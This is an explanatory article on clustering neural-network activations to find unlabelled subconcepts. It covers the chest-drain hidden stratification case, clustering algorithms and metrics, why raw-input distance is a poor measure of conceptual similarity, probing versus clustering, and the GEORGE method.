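# Clustering hidden-layer activations to find subconcepts, and choosing the layer

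## Background: broad classes, activations and clusters

Clustering hidden-layer activations is a way to look for distinctions that a neural network has learned even though nobody labelled them. An image classifier, for example, assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "car". The labels used to train it are often coarse, so every breed of dog is just labelled "dog". The network may still process huskies and pugs differently. If it does, its activations, the numbers it computes internally, should be close together for huskies and some distance from those for pugs. An algorithm that groups points by closeness could then separate the two breeds without any breed names.

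A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it and passes the result on. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Those near the input are shallow, and those near the output are deep. The list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input is that input's activation vector at that layer. If the layer has 1,000 units, the vector has 1,000 entries and represents the input as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A photograph has a different activation vector at every layer, so two photographs can be close together at one layer and far apart at another.

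A broad class is a coarse category used as a training label (many papers say "superclass"). A subclass is a finer category within it, with labels that the experimenter has but the model never saw. A subconcept is a finer distinction that the model itself represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Subclasses and subconcepts need not match. For example, a network may represent two labelled dog breeds in the same way but separate dogs on grass from dogs on sofas, which breed labels don't record. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, use "sub-concept" in much the same sense. For instance, a model trained with the label "contains vegetables" may also encode onions and carrots. They mostly search for sub-concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large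 learned set. They use clustering for mutually exclusive sub-concepts, which makes sense because ordinary clustering puts each input into a single group, and a stew with both onions and carrots belongs in two.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best-known medical case comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). The paper examined an existing network for CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. A radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and 80% of the pneumothorax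 cases had one.

The model detected pneumothorax much better in patients who had a drain than in those who didn't. Its AUC (the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without, and 0.87 overall. The patients without drains are untreated, and their lives may be at risk.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the underlying problem, in which a broad class contains unlabelled subclasses and the model performs unevenly across them. They also showed it under controlled conditions on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. A network trained only on the 20 broad labels could score more than 30 percentage points lower on the worst subclass than on its broad class as a whole. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each broad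 class, the variance in performance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of the unevenness reflected real differences between subclasses.

Reviewing errors by hand is slow and depends on what the reviewer happens to notice, so the team tried clustering. For each broad class, they recorded the test images' features just before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. They then ran k-means, which divides points into a preset number k of clusters, with k from 2 to 5. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most, a "high error cluster" and a "low error cluster". Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

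Of all the pneumothorax images, 80% showed a drain. The low-error cluster was close to this overall rate, at 84%, but the rate in the high-error cluster was only 17%, so that cluster contained mostly untreated patients. On CIFAR-100, bears made up 36% of the high-error cluster of carnivores and 6% of the low-error one. Forests and lamps showed weaker versions of the same pattern.

The method failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, and degenerative joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%, respectively. Yet the model's AUC was 0.98 for hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease. So a model can perform very differently on two subclasses even when k-means doesn't separate them in its final features.

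Even the success with drains is weaker evidence than it may look, because the clustering recovered a subconcept the radiologist had already found. Selecting clusters by error rate also favours groups on which the model fails, so the method would not report a subconcept that the model handles as well as the rest of its class. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the technique a first attempt and left open whether it would be useful in practice.

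Later work supports the finding about drains. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used a different clustering method on CXR-14 and a second collection, CheXpert, and again identified chest drains. On CheXpert, the model's performance differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant when they gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set. The exact proportions are less certain. In the CXR-14 annotations they used, drains appear in 49.5% of male and 42.8% of female pneumothorax cases, far below 80%, and they flag this disagreement as a reason for caution.

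### The basic procedure

Methods of this kind differ in their details, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Select the inputs of one broad class.
2. Run them through the trained model and record their activation vectors at one layer.
3. Normalise the vectors.
4. Optionally, reduce the number of dimensions.
5. Cluster the vectors.
6. Inspect examples from each cluster and work out what they share.

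Clustering each broad class separately keeps differences between the classes from dominating the clusters. If dog and car activations were clustered together, the largest gap would probably be between dogs and cars, a distinction already in the labels.

According to Olesen and colleagues, the most common choice for the second step is the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier's output. This layer is convenient and holds the information used in the final decision. However, late in training, its activations for inputs with the same label tend to shrink towards one point. This tendency, called neural collapse, can erase the differences that the search is meant to find.

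Normalising usually means dividing each vector by its length, which leaves only its direction. *DUNE* (2026), a method for disentangling neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, does this to a related kind of vector, which lists how much each unit in one layer contributed to a unit in the next. The clusters then reflect which units contributed but not how strongly, which loses useful information if strength distinguishes two subclasses.

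scikit-learn's *Clustering*, a guide to the algorithms in the Python library, warns that Euclidean distances become inflated in very high-dimensional spaces and suggests reducing the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) before running k-means. PCA keeps the directions along which the points vary most. Other methods go much further, such as the GEORGE algorithm, which compresses activations to one or two dimensions. Any such step can discard a direction that carries little of the total variation but separates two subclasses. Olesen and colleagues tried to limit this loss by training a small extra layer of 128 units on the classification task, so that the compressed vector would favor information that matters to the model's predictions.

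The last step depends on human judgement. When Olesen and colleagues looked through clusters for atelectasis, another form of lung collapse, they suspected that ECG cables explained the difference between clusters. To check, they labelled random samples of 100 images. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the sample from the worst-performing cluster and 10% of the sample from the best. ECG cables are easy to see, but Olesen and colleagues were not medical experts and might well have missed a subtler feature.

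### Three clustering algorithms

K-means starts from k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres barely move. This reduces the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres, Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖², where xᵢ is a point and μⱼ a centre. K-means suits round clusters of similar spread and tends to split long or curved ones. The result depends on the starting centres, so users normally run it several times. It also returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any. Gaussian mixture models relax the assumption about shape by letting clusters differ in spread and stretch. Olesen and colleagues found that these models were the most common choice for finding groups on which a model underperforms.

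Ward's method is an agglomerative algorithm. It starts with every point as its own cluster and, at each step, merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance within clusters, until one cluster contains every point. Because it uses the same measure of spread as k-means, it also favours compact groups, and it gives more even sizes than the other common merging rules. Unlike k-means, it produces a tree of merges, which an experimenter can cut high up for a few large groups or lower down for many small ones. This is useful when it is unknown how fine the subconcepts are.

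HDBSCAN treats clusters as dense regions separated by sparser ones. It first gives each point a core distance, the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, which is small in crowded areas. It then redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. The algorithm links all the points into a tree with the smallest possible total distance, then removes the longest links first, tracking which groups stay together as the tree breaks up. The clusters can have any shape and differ in density, and *DUNE* prefers the method to k-means because the user doesn't have to fix the number of clusters in advance. The user does set a minimum cluster size, and HDBSCAN marks smaller fragments as noise, so it can miss a rare subclass.

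Researchers have long used hierarchical trees to study hidden layers. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words. A recurrent network feeds its previous hidden state back in with each new input. Elman encoded each of the 29 words in the vocabulary as a string of 31 bits with a different single bit switched on, so the inputs gave no information about which words were nouns. After training, he froze the network, recorded the activations of its 150 hidden units for every word in the stream, averaged the vectors for each word and clustered the averages. The tree split into verbs and nouns, with nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and animate nouns into human and nonhuman.

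Elman notes in a footnote that the hidden units also respond to the preceding words, and that words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words. Averaging over contexts could therefore group nouns together even in a network that had learned nothing. Clustering individual occurrences avoids this problem, and the procedure above likewise clusters individual images. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) had already reported this kind of analysis before Elman, clustering the hidden patterns of a network of the same design trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

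### Scoring clusters against known subclasses

When an experimenter does hold subclass labels, it is possible to measure how well the clusters recover them, a property known as clusterability. Suppose that a class contains three huskies and three pugs, and that an algorithm returns three clusters:

| | Huskies | Pugs |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 2 |

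Purity is the share of items that belong to the most common subclass of their cluster. Here it is (2 + 1 + 2)/6, or 0.83, which is not far above the average of 0.70 from dividing the six dogs into three pairs at random. Purity also rises as clusters get smaller, and it reaches 1 when every item is in its own cluster. Unequal subclasses inflate it too. With drains in 80% of images, a single cluster containing every image would score 0.80.

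The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs. Six dogs make 15 pairs. Two of these pairs share both a breed and a cluster, and eight differ in both, so the clustering agrees with the breeds on 10 pairs out of 15, or 0.67. Random clusterings with the same cluster sizes agree on 0.56 of the pairs on average. The index rescales the result so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

ARI = (0.67 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.24

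Adjusted mutual information (AMI) asks how much knowing a dog's cluster reduces uncertainty about its breed. With two equally common breeds the uncertainty is 1 bit. Clusters 1 and 3 remove it entirely and cluster 2 removes none, so the mutual information is 2/3 of a bit, or 0.67. Random clusters of this size would give 0.40 bits on average. The score also needs an upper reference, usually the mean of the uncertainty about breed (1 bit) and about cluster (1.58 bits), which is 1.29:

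AMI = (0.67 − 0.40)/(1.29 − 0.40) ≈ 0.30

Some implementations use the larger of the two uncertainties instead of the mean, which would lower this score to about 0.23. AMI values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same option.

All three scores need subclass labels, which someone searching for unknown subconcepts doesn't have. One substitute is the silhouette coefficient, which scikit-learn defines for each point as (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the mean distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the mean distance to the points in the next nearest cluster. A high value indicates tight, well-separated clusters, but the clusters could differ in any property, including image brightness.

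Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, faced this problem with a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on 223,228 chest X-rays. They instead judged clusters by whether the classifier's performance differed between them and whether recorded facts about the patients and images could explain them. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups they found, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and camera position. The range was wider partly because the proportion of enlarged hearts varied from 8% to 61% across the 15 groups, but sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier detects, also varied widely.

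Bissoto and colleagues combined the classifier's predictions with features from a separate, non-medical model of images and text. The clusters may therefore reflect distinctions present in that model's features but not in the classifier's, so they are not direct evidence of the classifier's own subconcepts. Many clusters corresponded to recorded attributes, most strongly the angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices. Others remained partly unexplained. For example, two clusters both contained many images with support devices and had no other known distinguishing feature, but the classifier detected 39% (±18 points) of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

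## Why distance between raw inputs is not conceptual similarity

Every method described so far clusters numbers that a network computed. It would be simpler to leave out the network and cluster the photographs or sentences themselves. The argument that this gives poor groups has three premises:

1. Clustering needs a distance.
2. Distance between raw inputs gives every pixel or token the same weight.
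3. Concepts survive shifts, changes of lighting and changes of background, which alter most pixels.

If all three hold, inputs that share a concept can be far apart and unrelated inputs can be close together, so clustering will tend to group inputs by brightness, position and background.

The first premise is true of k-means, Ward's method and HDBSCAN. All three group points by distance, so switching between them won't fix an unsuitable distance measure. The second follows from the formula for Euclidean distance, √Σᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of pixel i in two images. The formula gives a pixel of sky the same weight as a pixel of the dog's ear. Text has the same problem. In the simplest encoding, each word has its own entry and any two different words are √2 apart, so "doctor" is as far from "physician" as from "carpet". Elman encoded his 29 words this way, so clustering the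 input vectors could not have separated his nouns from his verbs.

The third premise is easiest to see with lighting. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. If the numbers range from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to each one brightens the image and moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. Changing every number in an 8 × 8 patch by 0.4 moves the image exactly as far, and that patch, a sixteenth of the picture, could contain the dog's whole head.

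### Stripes and grey

A row of eight pixels shows the problem. Shifting the stripes 1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0 by one pixel gives 0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1. The pattern is the same, but all eight pixels differ by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the rows is √8, or about 2.83. A uniform grey row, with every pixel at 0.5, has no stripes, but each pixel differs from the original by only 0.5, so the distance is √(8 × 0.25), or about 1.41. The striped row is therefore twice as close to the grey row as to its own shifted copy. If k-means put the two striped rows in one cluster, the cluster's centre would be their mean, which is the grey row.

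A single feature, the number of changes between adjacent pixels, fixes this. The three rows score 7, 7 and 0, so the striped rows are at distance 0 from each other and 7 from grey. Shallow layers of image networks compute similar local features. A person could also correct for shifts by hand, for instance by comparing one row with every shifted copy of the other and keeping the smallest distance. But this requires knowing in advance which changes don't matter, and nobody can list them all for a concept like "dog".

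Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, ran into this problem with MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. They gave two digits the same label to create a class with two known subclasses, then reduced the raw pixels with PCA and clustered them with DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm related to HDBSCAN. This separated 0s from 1s, but not 1s from 8s. Clustering the explanations of a trained classifier's decisions did separate the 1s from the 8s. Kage and Andreadis attribute the difference to the raw method's dependence on exact pixel positions. This is consistent with the digits' shapes, since 1s and 8s both have ink in the middle of the image and 0s don't.

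### Concentration of distances

An unsuitable distance measure works even worse in high dimensions. Suppose each of d pixels takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two such images is a sum of d terms, each with a mean of 1/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.20. The sum has a mean of d/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.20√d, so its spread relative to its mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With 10 pixels, distances average about 1.27 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 3,072 pixels, they average 22.6 with a standard deviation of 0.24, about 1% of the mean, so an image's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other image.

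Photographs are less extreme than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and so aren't independent. Having many dimensions also does no harm if all of them carry relevant information. Imagine two Gaussian clouds of points in 3,072 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Squared distances within a cloud average 6,144, with a standard deviation of about 157. If the centres of the clouds differ by 2 in every dimension, squared distances between clouds are larger by 12,288 on average, so the clouds are easy to tell apart. If the centres differ by 2 in only one dimension, the average increase is 4, which is too small to notice against a standard deviation of 157.

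The damage therefore comes mostly from irrelevant dimensions. Concentration alone can't explain why activations cluster better than pixels, since a vector of 1,000 activations is also high-dimensional. Training can help by making more of the variation relevant.

### Pixels against pretrained features

Researchers have measured how much using raw pixels hurts clustering on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs divided equally among ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels. Researchers usually ask for ten clusters and match each one to a different class, choosing the matching that gives the highest accuracy. Accuracy is the share of images that land in the cluster matched to their class, and guessing would give about 10%.

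The table compares k-means on pixels with k-means on the features of three pretrained networks. The pixel figures are baselines from *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025). *CLUBench* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the three networks. The two ResNets are classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. The last column is for photographs of 15 dog breeds, where guessing would give about 7%.

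| Input to k-means | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on 15 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 22.9% | 10.5% |
| ResNet-18 features | 64.0% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 features | 70.2% | 95.9% |
| CLIP features | 86.6% | 51.4% |

The poor results on pixels are not specific to k-means. *Deep Clustering via Probabilistic Ratio-Cut Optimization* (2025) applied a different algorithm to raw inputs and to features from a self-supervised network, which is trained without labels. Accuracy was 24.3% on the raw inputs and 71.0% on the features.

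Xiao and colleagues warn that such scores may partly reflect class information from pretraining. The concern is most serious for the ResNets on the dog breeds, because the ResNets learned from ImageNet labels, which include those breeds. In that case k-means is largely recovering distinctions that people had already labelled.

Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, obtained much higher scores with a method called TURTLE, which doesn't use distances to centres at all. It begins with a random division of the images into a given number of groups. It trains a linear classifier on pretrained features to reproduce that division, measures the classifier's loss, changes the division to reduce the loss, and repeats. With features from several networks, it minimises

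Σₖ Σₓ loss(wₖφₖ(x), τ(x)) − γH

Here φₖ(x) is the feature vector of image x from network k, wₖ is the linear classifier trained on those features, and τ(x) is the group currently assigned to x. H is the entropy of the group sizes, summed over the networks, and is largest when the groups are equal in size. Without H, TURTLE could put every image in one group, because any classifier can reproduce that division perfectly. Gadetsky and colleagues show that, in a simplified case with two groups, minimising the loss favours divisions with a wide margin (a large gap between the boundary and the nearest points).

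They combined several versions of CLIP with DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. TURTLE scored between 98.5% and 99.0% on CIFAR-10, whereas k-means on combined CLIP and DINOv2 features reached 85.9%. The preference for equal groups suits CIFAR-10, whose classes are all the same size, but it would work much less well for finding a rare subclass.

In a 2025 successor, *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, Baydar and Akbas trained 50 small classifiers on DINOv2 features to give each image the same label as its near neighbours. The best-scoring version reached 99.3%, matching the figure they list for TURTLE on DINOv2 alone. DINOv2's training used no labels or captions, so leaked class names don't explain these results.

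The choice of features still matters with the newer methods. *Hierarchical Textual Knowledge for Enhanced Image Clustering* (2026) used information from text to improve TURTLE on a single feature space, but only raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.5% to 92.1%. Yet *On the Provable Importance of Gradients for Language-Assisted Image Clustering* (2025) described CIFAR-10 as no longer challenging.

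### Where raw inputs cluster well

The argument against raw inputs depends on its third premise, which fails for data that don't vary in irrelevant ways. Well-separated Gaussian groups are the clearest case. If the groups are equally large, round and equally spread, the probability that a point belongs to a group falls with its squared distance from the group's centre, so the best possible rule is to assign each point to the nearest centre. With two centres six standard deviations apart, only 0.13% of points fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. A network can barely improve on this, so synthetic data of this sort are a poor test of whether activations help.

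K-means also does fairly well on centred digits, reaching 83.5% on a set of 8 × 8 handwritten digits in tests by Xiao and colleagues. The set's creators had already scaled and centred the digits. Each of the 64 values is the number of inked pixels in a small block of a larger image, so a slight shift changes the values little. This preprocessing removed much of the variation in size and position that a network would otherwise have to handle.

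Pretrained features can even be a disadvantage with digits. In *Deep Clustering via Probabilistic Ratio-Cut Optimization*, ordinary spectral clustering, which groups images using a graph of their similarities, scored 70.1% on MNIST, while TURTLE on one pretrained feature space scored 57.3%. The paper suggests that linear boundaries separate greyscale images less well in these feature spaces. TURTLE scored 98.0% when it combined two feature spaces, but k-means on the same two spaces scored only 68.9%.

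K-means can work well on raw tabular data because someone has already chosen what to measure. Xiao and colleagues report that it scored 98.4% on two varieties of rice described by ten measurements, and 96.7% on 178 wines from three grape varieties described by 13. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from the settings that best matched the true labels. On a different set of wines, described by 11 measurements and sorted into five quality grades, k-means scored 32.0%. About 45% of those wines have the most common grade, so putting them all in one cluster would have scored higher. Distances between chemical measurements can evidently help identify a wine's grape variety but be almost useless for predicting how a taster will grade it.

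Even with good columns, the distance depends on the units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by a million.

### No similarity is neutral

This dependence on units raises a philosophical objection. If pixel distance is only one way of weighting features, then so is distance between activations, and it is unclear why either should count as real similarity.

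In *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), Satosi Watanabe stated the objection mathematically, in what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. If every subset of a collection of n distinct objects counts as a property, there are 2ⁿ properties. Two objects share a property if the subset contains both. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out of such a subset, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. With two swans and a duckling, there are eight properties, and every pair shares two. The swans are therefore no more alike than a swan and the duckling, unless some properties count for more than others.

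There is some reason to call "white" a genuine property and "either the first swan or the duckling" a contrived one, but which properties look genuine depends partly on the vocabulary we start with. If we start with "white" and "large", we can define a property P as "white if and only if large", and P looks contrived. If we start with "white" and P instead, we have to define "large" as "white if and only if P", and then "large" looks contrived.

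In "Seven Strictures on Similarity", Nelson Goodman (1972) reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He argued that calling two things similar conveys little until someone specifies in what respect. At an airport, for example, a bystander may compare suitcases by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner, so which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them.

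I think Watanabe and Goodman are right that no weighting is correct for every purpose. This applies to pixels as much as to activations, because weighting every pixel equally is also a choice.

Counting changes worked for the stripes but fails on other tasks. A bar on the left, 1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0, and a bar on the right, 0,0,0,0,0,0,1,1, have one change each, so the count is the same for both, whereas their pixel distance is 2.

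One weighting can still be better than another for a given purpose. Squared distance between activations is Σⱼ(fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(y))², where fⱼ is the network's j-th feature. Training shapes these features to suit a task, so activations give one weighting among many, and different training gives a different one. For example, CLIP features score 16 points higher than ResNet-50 features on CIFAR-10 but 44 points lower on dog breeds.

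Whether broad or fine classes are easier to recover also varies by dataset. Baydar and Akbas recovered the 100 subclasses of CIFAR-100 with 88.1% accuracy but its 20 broad classes with 74.2%. One of those broad classes combines clouds, forests, mountains and seas, which look unlike each other. Gadetsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a part of ImageNet with 13 broad classes and 260 fine ones, where TURTLE scored 73.1% on the broad classes and 85.5% on the fine ones. In another part, with 17 broad classes of living things and 68 fine ones, TURTLE did better on the broad classes, scoring 96.0% against 87.0% on the fine ones.

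Human categories are still related to these features, however. Gadetsky and colleagues ran TURTLE with 50 different settings on each of 26 datasets. For each resulting division of a dataset into groups, they trained a linear classifier on some of the examples and checked how well it predicted the groups of the rest. Divisions that were easier to predict tended to agree better with the human labels (average correlation 0.61). Some of this agreement may come from the pretraining data, since people chose or captioned many of the images in it.

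The objection matters less if the goal is to find a model's subconcepts than if it is to find the true kinds of dog. A radiologist might group X-rays by disease, while a classifier's activations for the same X-rays might cluster by whether a chest drain is visible. Both groupings are legitimate, but only the second is evidence about the classifier.

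## What the model must have learned

A cluster of X-rays with chest drains is evidence about a classifier only if the classifier's own activations register the drains. Discussions of such clusters often run together four different claims about a distinction between subclasses:

1. **Present.** The inputs differ in some way that could tell the subclasses apart.
2. **Decodable.** A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained with subclass labels on one layer's activations, can tell them apart.
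3. **Clusterable.** An algorithm without subclass labels puts them in different clusters.
4. **Used.** The distinction affects the model's output.

The first three are nested, at least for k-means. A network computes its activations from the inputs, so they can't contain a distinction the inputs lack. K-means assigns a vector x to the centre μⱼ with the smallest ‖x − μⱼ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μⱼ·x + ‖μⱼ‖². The term ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, so the choice depends only on scores that are linear in x. If the clusters match the subclasses, a linear probe could therefore match them too. Use doesn't fit this order, because a model can ignore a distinction that forms clear clusters or depend on one that forms none.

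### A case for each gap

A feature can be present in a network's inputs without being reliably decodable from its last hidden layer. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature that a linear classifier can compute, and the other 16 carried a hard feature, based on exclusive-or, that no linear classifier can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably read the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when separate tests showed that the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better. Probes could still recover single input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the input information without combining it into the hard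 feature.

A failed probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen layer (*Excess Separability*, 2026), so it is weaker evidence than this case may suggest.

A linear probe can decode some features that clustering misses. Suppose a photograph's background shifts its activation vector by 10 units in one direction, and the dog's breed shifts it by 4 units in another, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in each direction. A linear probe can identify the breed with 97.7% accuracy, but k-means with two clusters will split the photographs by background because that reduces the squared distance within clusters more. Four clusters would recover the breeds here, but with ten two-valued features as strong as the background, plus breed, there would be 2,048 combinations to separate.

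Hermann and Lampinen saw something similar when they trained networks to report both the easy and the hard feature. These networks had to represent both, but the distances between their activation vectors closely resembled those in a network trained on the easy feature alone. They didn't cluster the vectors, but an algorithm that uses these distances would probably group them by the easy feature.

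Networks can also rank differently under probing and clustering. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) compared ImageNet classifiers trained with nine loss functions and regularisation methods. Earlier work had found that the standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the best features for linear classifiers on new datasets. In this comparison, several alternatives, including a sigmoid loss and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), gave better clusters than softmax cross-entropy, especially for cat and dog breeds.

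Hidden-layer activations can form clusters that the model doesn't use in its output. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and the "dog" score is the value of the first. Huskies have activations near (5, 5) and pugs near (5, −5). A clustering algorithm can easily separate them, but both breeds get a score of about 5. In general, a difference at right angles to the output weights has no effect on the output.

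The evidence from real networks mostly concerns probes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 method called amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. A probe's accuracy at reading a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on that property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output much more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

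The opposite mismatch also occurs, as in the bone X-rays described earlier, where k-means barely separated groups on which the classifier performed very differently.

### Why broad labels might teach fine distinctions

A network trained with the single label "dog" for every breed gets no direct signal to separate huskies from pugs. Nguyen and Kornblith describe two ways it could learn the label. It could learn features that all dogs share, or it could learn separate features for each breed and combine them, so that a high score on either the husky or the pug features raises the score for "dog". Both strategies can produce the right label, but only the second requires the network to distinguish breeds.

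Whether a network learns separate features for each subclass or features common to all of them seems to depend on how much the subclasses have in common. Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on broad classes from ImageNet and clustered the activations within each class. They measured how well the clusters matched the true subclasses using adjusted mutual information (AMI). When the classes followed a natural hierarchy, AMI was low but above zero throughout the network. It rose sharply when they put unrelated subclasses under one label. They suggest that separate features may be the simplest solution when the subclasses look little alike.

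Networks also tend to learn the easiest feature at the expense of others. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were shape and colour, colour was nearly perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. When they were shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. The neglected feature was sometimes less decodable than before training. So a network may fail to learn a subclass distinction because an easier feature already predicts the broad label.

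Researchers have proposed more direct tests of which strategy a network uses. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) measures how well single neurons separate one subclass from the rest of its broad class, in networks trained on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100. It counts only the most selective neurons, since most neurons needn't respond to any given subclass. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes a test that needs only the model's output. The test gradually blends one image into another from the same broad class and records the predicted probability of that class. If the probability stays near 1 throughout, the network probably treats the two images as one group, while a dip suggests it treats them as two. Blended photographs look unnatural, which could also cause dips, so the test compares pairs from different subclasses with pairs from the same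 subclass.

Nguyen and Kornblith clustered four other datasets using networks trained on ImageNet subclasses and networks trained on broad classes. Training on the finer labels gave only slightly better clusters on three of the datasets. It helped a great deal on the fourth, a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes.

### GEORGE

GEORGE finds subclasses on which a classifier does badly and then trains a better classifier, without subclass labels. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) bases the method on a simple model of how the data arise. Each input has several hidden yes-or-no attributes, Z, and each combination of attributes is a subclass. The attributes determine a vector of hidden features, V, in which each feature follows a Gaussian distribution. A fixed function turns the features into the input, X = g(V). The label, Y = h(Z),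 depends on only some of the attributes. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, one attribute is the kind of bird and another is the background, but the label depends only on the kind of bird.

Under this model, each subclass has a Gaussian distribution in the space of V, so clustering in that space could recover the subclasses. Nobody can observe V, so GEORGE clusters a trained classifier's activations instead. This substitution is theoretically the weakest step, because training a network to predict Y doesn't obviously require it to preserve attributes that don't affect Y.

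Sohoni and colleagues use the model to show why classifiers do badly on rare subclasses. Suppose one class has a common subclass centred at (4, 4) and a rare one at (−4, 2), and the other class has a common subclass centred at (−4, −4) and a rare one at (4, −2). As the rare subclasses' share of the data and the spread of every subclass shrink towards zero, ordinary training of a linear classifier approaches the rule "choose the first class if x₁ + x₂ > 0". In the first class, the centre of the common subclass scores 8 but the centre of the rare one scores −2, so the classifier gets almost all of the rare subclass wrong. The rule "4x₂ − x₁ > 0" gives both centres a score of 12, so the failure is avoidable if the training procedure has labels showing which points belong to the rare subclass.

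GEORGE tries to supply this information in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the broad labels and record its penultimate-layer activations, separately for each broad class.
2. Reduce them to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The alternative is to keep only the "loss component", which is each vector's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary.
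3. Fit Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 clusters and keep the version with the highest average silhouette score. The same score decides between UMAP and the loss component.
4. Over-cluster by splitting each cluster into five. Keep a piece as a new cluster if it is large enough and has a higher silhouette score than its points had before the split. GEORGE skips this step for the one-dimensional loss component.
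5. Train a new classifier f to minimise the average loss of whichever cluster has the highest:

min over f of max over c of (1/n꜀) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n꜀ is the number of training examples in cluster c, and the sum runs over those examples.

Sohoni and colleagues inspected clusters and found that k-means and ordinary Gaussian mixtures often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. Small groups are often the ones that a classifier gets wrong. Over-clustering addresses this problem, but too many clusters can reduce accuracy. On a set of digits, worst-subclass accuracy was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with 100.

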